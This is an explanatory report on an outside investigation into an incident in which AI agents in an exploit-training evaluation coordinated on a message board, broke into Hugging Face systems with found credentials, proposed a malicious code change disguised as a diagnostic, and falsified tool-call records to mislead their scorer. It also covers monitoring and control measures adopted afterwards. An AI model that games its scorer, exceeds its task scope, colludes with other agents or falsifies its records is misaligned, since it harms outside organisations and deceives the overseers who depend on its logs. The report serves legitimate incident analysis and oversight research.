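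OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for the board's location. This time an analysis agent traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had posted them (95% interval: about 86% to 97%), and found a likely author for nearly all the others. The investigators concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the text of those transcripts included only a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts stopped too early, and others had lost recent activity when the agent's computing environment crashed and restarted.

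The larger set changed the findings. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been, and they didn't yet know that some agents had falsified records of their tool calls. A search for signs of a break-in finds transcripts that mention it but can miss much of the work that led up to it.

The shop could test its own log the same way, by tracing 100 random changes in its order database back to the agent's steps. The investigators' test covered only the main message board, but agents also exchanged files and messages through other services. The investigators believe these services carried only a small share of the traffic.

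The message board was not entirely reliable evidence either. OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system it ran on. The investigators found failed attempts to edit or delete messages and no successful ones, but they had no transcripts from those last days.

OpenAI replaced the software service on July 6, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, and this erased the messages on an earlier board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. However, OpenAI also reports that it preserved the old service's storage, so some of those messages may still exist.

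### Rebuilding the timeline

The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore searched for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date or receiving a dated reply from a website. They estimated the times in between from the number of messages:

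time = *t*₁ + (*k* / *n*) × (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Here *t*₁ and *t*₂ are two known times, *n* is the number of messages between them, and *k* is the number since *t*₁. Suppose an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again 100 messages later at 10:50. The fortieth message after 10:00 would get an estimated time of 10:20. The method treats every message as taking equally long, so a single slow command can shift all the estimates around it.

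The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding one known time and estimating it from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. These figures are probably too favourable, because known times tend to cluster, which makes them easy to estimate. OpenAI also retrieved 20 exact times to compare with the investigators' times. The ten times that agents had seen were accurate to within seconds, and the ten that the investigators had estimated were accurate to within a few minutes.

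OpenAI's technical report includes its own table of events, so the two timelines can be compared:

| Event in July (UTC) | Investigators | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start the main message board | 8th, 23:00 | 8th, 16:01 |
| An agent finds Hugging Face credentials | 10th, about 09:40 | 10th, 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first reveals its files | 11th, about 04:40 | 11th, 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11th, about 16:00 | 11th, 16:07 |

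The seven-hour difference in the first row is probably because OpenAI counts the first folder and the investigators count the first message. The investigators describe an agent that created test folders in the service about seven hours before it used one to ask other agents for help. The close agreement in the other rows is encouraging, but the accounts are not fully independent, because the investigators took some technical details of the attack from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's earlier accounts.

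The investigators write that the agent found two working credentials on July 10, while OpenAI counts 14, and neither explains the difference.

Hugging Face's records are valuable because the company made them independently of OpenAI and the agents' transcripts. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, the company had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI had just found among the agents' files. In its own investigation, it had also found the address of OpenAI's software service and an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face reports cutting off the intruders on July 13, and the transcripts show agents losing access at the same time. Investigators could therefore use the company's timeline to confirm which systems the agents had reached and when.

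### Sorting the messages

Simple text patterns could sort about 93% of the board's entries by form, such as questions, results or pieces of files. About 1.05 million of the 1.2 million entries belonged to 5,855 files.

It was harder to tell what a message was for. The first request for help on the board ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it meant that nothing in the program it was attacking used the output of the bug it had to exploit, but a reader would have to know the agent's task to understand this.

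The investigators therefore started from the transcripts. Sol went through them in sections. In each section, it picked out up to five important messages the agent had written and ten it had read, and noted what they meant in context. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then assigned each message to one of 56 kinds of work.

This produced about 110,000 messages, many more than were on the board. Some were duplicates, and others were probably messages that agents had tried and failed to post. Terra also couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with transcripts from tampering with the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories. They did this work at the last minute and had no chance to check how much context Terra had received. They estimated that about 60% of the board's traffic on the afternoon of July 11 concerned Hugging Face. That estimate is good enough to show a major shift in activity,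 but a difference of a few percentage points between categories would mean little.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

To study motives, the investigators chose the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. Sol read their transcripts and tagged every reason that each agent gave in its reasoning. These were some of the results:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
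|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared systems or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Following another agent's assignment or dividing up the work | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two reasons are almost equally common, so these tags alone can't show which mattered more. When Sol had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other runs for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. They also warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might look for the record of an earlier run either to copy its solution or to see how the scorer had treated it.

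The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer. The stronger evidence for this is what the agents already had. They could calculate any flag, so a stolen answer key would have done little for them. Many were also confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and information about the scorer might have helped with the obstacle they thought they faced. Most activity on the board before the attack also went into making a cheated result look legitimate.

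In its technical report, OpenAI instead emphasises the agents' search for solutions online. The company's blog post from the same day is closer to the investigators' view. In it, OpenAI explains that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. The investigators' ranking of the motives seems right, but it doesn't mean that the agents had no interest in answers.

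Many agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of awareness, so they could tell that agents often wrote such things but not exactly how often.

None of this shows that the stated reasons caused the attack. An obvious test would be to resample HPIM from the point where an agent joined, with its belief about the scorer removed. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and even its own researchers couldn't use it. Sol was available, but it had powered only about 5% of the attackers, and its choices wouldn't show what HPIM would have done.

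After the incident, OpenAI ran a related experiment that measured how often a model compromised computer systems during ExploitGym. Compromises could be more than 100 times less common when the model ran with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's public products. The result suggests that the agents' circumstances mattered a great deal, but it doesn't distinguish between possible motives.

### Falsified records

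In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, the agents falsified records of tool calls to mislead the scorer, so the recorded command or result was not the real one. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

The true number is probably higher. The classifier missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. An earlier search for deception had found no falsified tool calls, and the investigators added a specific search for them only on their third visit. They can't rule out subtler falsifications. They consider large ones unlikely because they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate seriousness too.

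A hash chain would not have exposed these records, since an entry can already be false when the recorder writes it. The investigators could recognise many of them because the agents had discussed their experiments in their reasoning and on the board. An agent that did not mention such an experiment would have been much harder to catch.

OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is difficult to reconcile with the investigators' finding of altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the monitors use a different log or if OpenAI was describing different attempts, but neither document settles the question. The discrepancy matters because OpenAI's plans rely heavily on monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions.

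The investigators also counted how many agents had expressed an interest in tampering with their transcripts. Using their final classifier, they found clear interest in at least 20%. Their earlier estimates were around 50%, but used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. For 1,300 agents, those rates amount to at least 260 and around 650. Correcting for the classifier's error rate wouldn't resolve the difference, because the estimate depends on what counts as tampering.

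### Relying on a model that took part

Sol made some ordinary mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to find some of these errors, and they expect others remain.

The investigators were more concerned that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as a harmless diagnostic. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When they had a second Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

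The investigators also couldn't rule out that Sol was misleading them on purpose. Other Sol agents had taken part in the attack, and reading about agents that helped each other might have made Sol more inclined to do the same. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have detected any.

This weakness affects some findings more than others. People or ordinary software can check the message counts and traced authors against the original text. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans depends much more on Sol's judgement. Sol found only a few weak examples, but a reader that describes a deceptive act as harmless would also tend to undercount such acts. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to the finding that only three to six agents considered alerting a human and none did.

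A model from another company could have repeated part of the reading as a check. Some readers asked after publication whether OpenAI's terms had allowed this, which is unclear from the published terms. The investigators could also have planted known examples of deception in copies of the transcripts and measured how many Sol found, though that would have taken time from a six-day investigation.

### The access terms and their critics

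OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, and METR's earlier questions about the role of training and about worse behaviour in other circumstances.

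The investigation covered an agreed period, June 26 to July 13. It left out the origin of the behaviour, because agents had used improvised message boards during training since May, and its last stage, when they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. The investigators' private report included more than 100 raw excerpts of reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators had to paraphrase or drop the rest. The company also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals mentioned in the text. Readers can't verify this or compare the paraphrases with the originals.

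The data stayed at OpenAI, so the investigators couldn't check details after they left. For example, they describe an agent that other agents had pressed to sacrifice its own task for an experiment. Its reasoning suggests that it agreed, but the investigators only added the story after leaving and couldn't confirm that it went through with the experiment.

Some readers objected that the team was too small, the questions too narrow and the main model unavailable. One argued that the investigation wasn't independent because OpenAI could edit the result and decide whether to invite the same people again. Another thought the investigators should have refused to continue without seeing the transcripts from when the agents began to collaborate.

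The investigators had acknowledged some of this pressure in their report. They write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their judgement while drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free credits, and they regard OpenAI's cooperation as a strong precedent.

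Their position has some support, because the terms didn't prevent them from improving the evidence or reporting something awkward. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and eventually gave them more than four times as many transcripts. They also published their finding about falsified records, which fits poorly with OpenAI's account.

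The objection about scope is harder to answer. OpenAI's technical report describes how cheating and serious unauthorised communication became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model. But METR and Redwood's researchers had no mandate to check those claims, which matter most for judging whether something similar could happen again.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI had received warnings well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through the software service. The staff decided they didn't need to stop the run. The company had enough information to investigate further, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the message board was.

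Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the chains of thought of its internal coding agents. By late August, it had extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models, and it wants to cover every task in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something concerning. The most serious alerts go to someone on call day and night, who can end the experiment. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

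OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on behaviour nobody has seen before. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, so OpenAI is writing rules for when staff must escalate a case and who can stop a run.

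The changes to record-keeping are more limited. OpenAI is introducing a common standard for monitoring account access and network activity across its research systems, and adding sensors to the machines that run agents' environments. These could give a future auditor a second record to compare with the transcripts. But the plan in the technical report doesn't include a timestamp for every action or a transcript that survives when an agent's environment restarts. Because the investigators lacked both, they had to estimate when most actions took place and work out how much of each transcript was missing.
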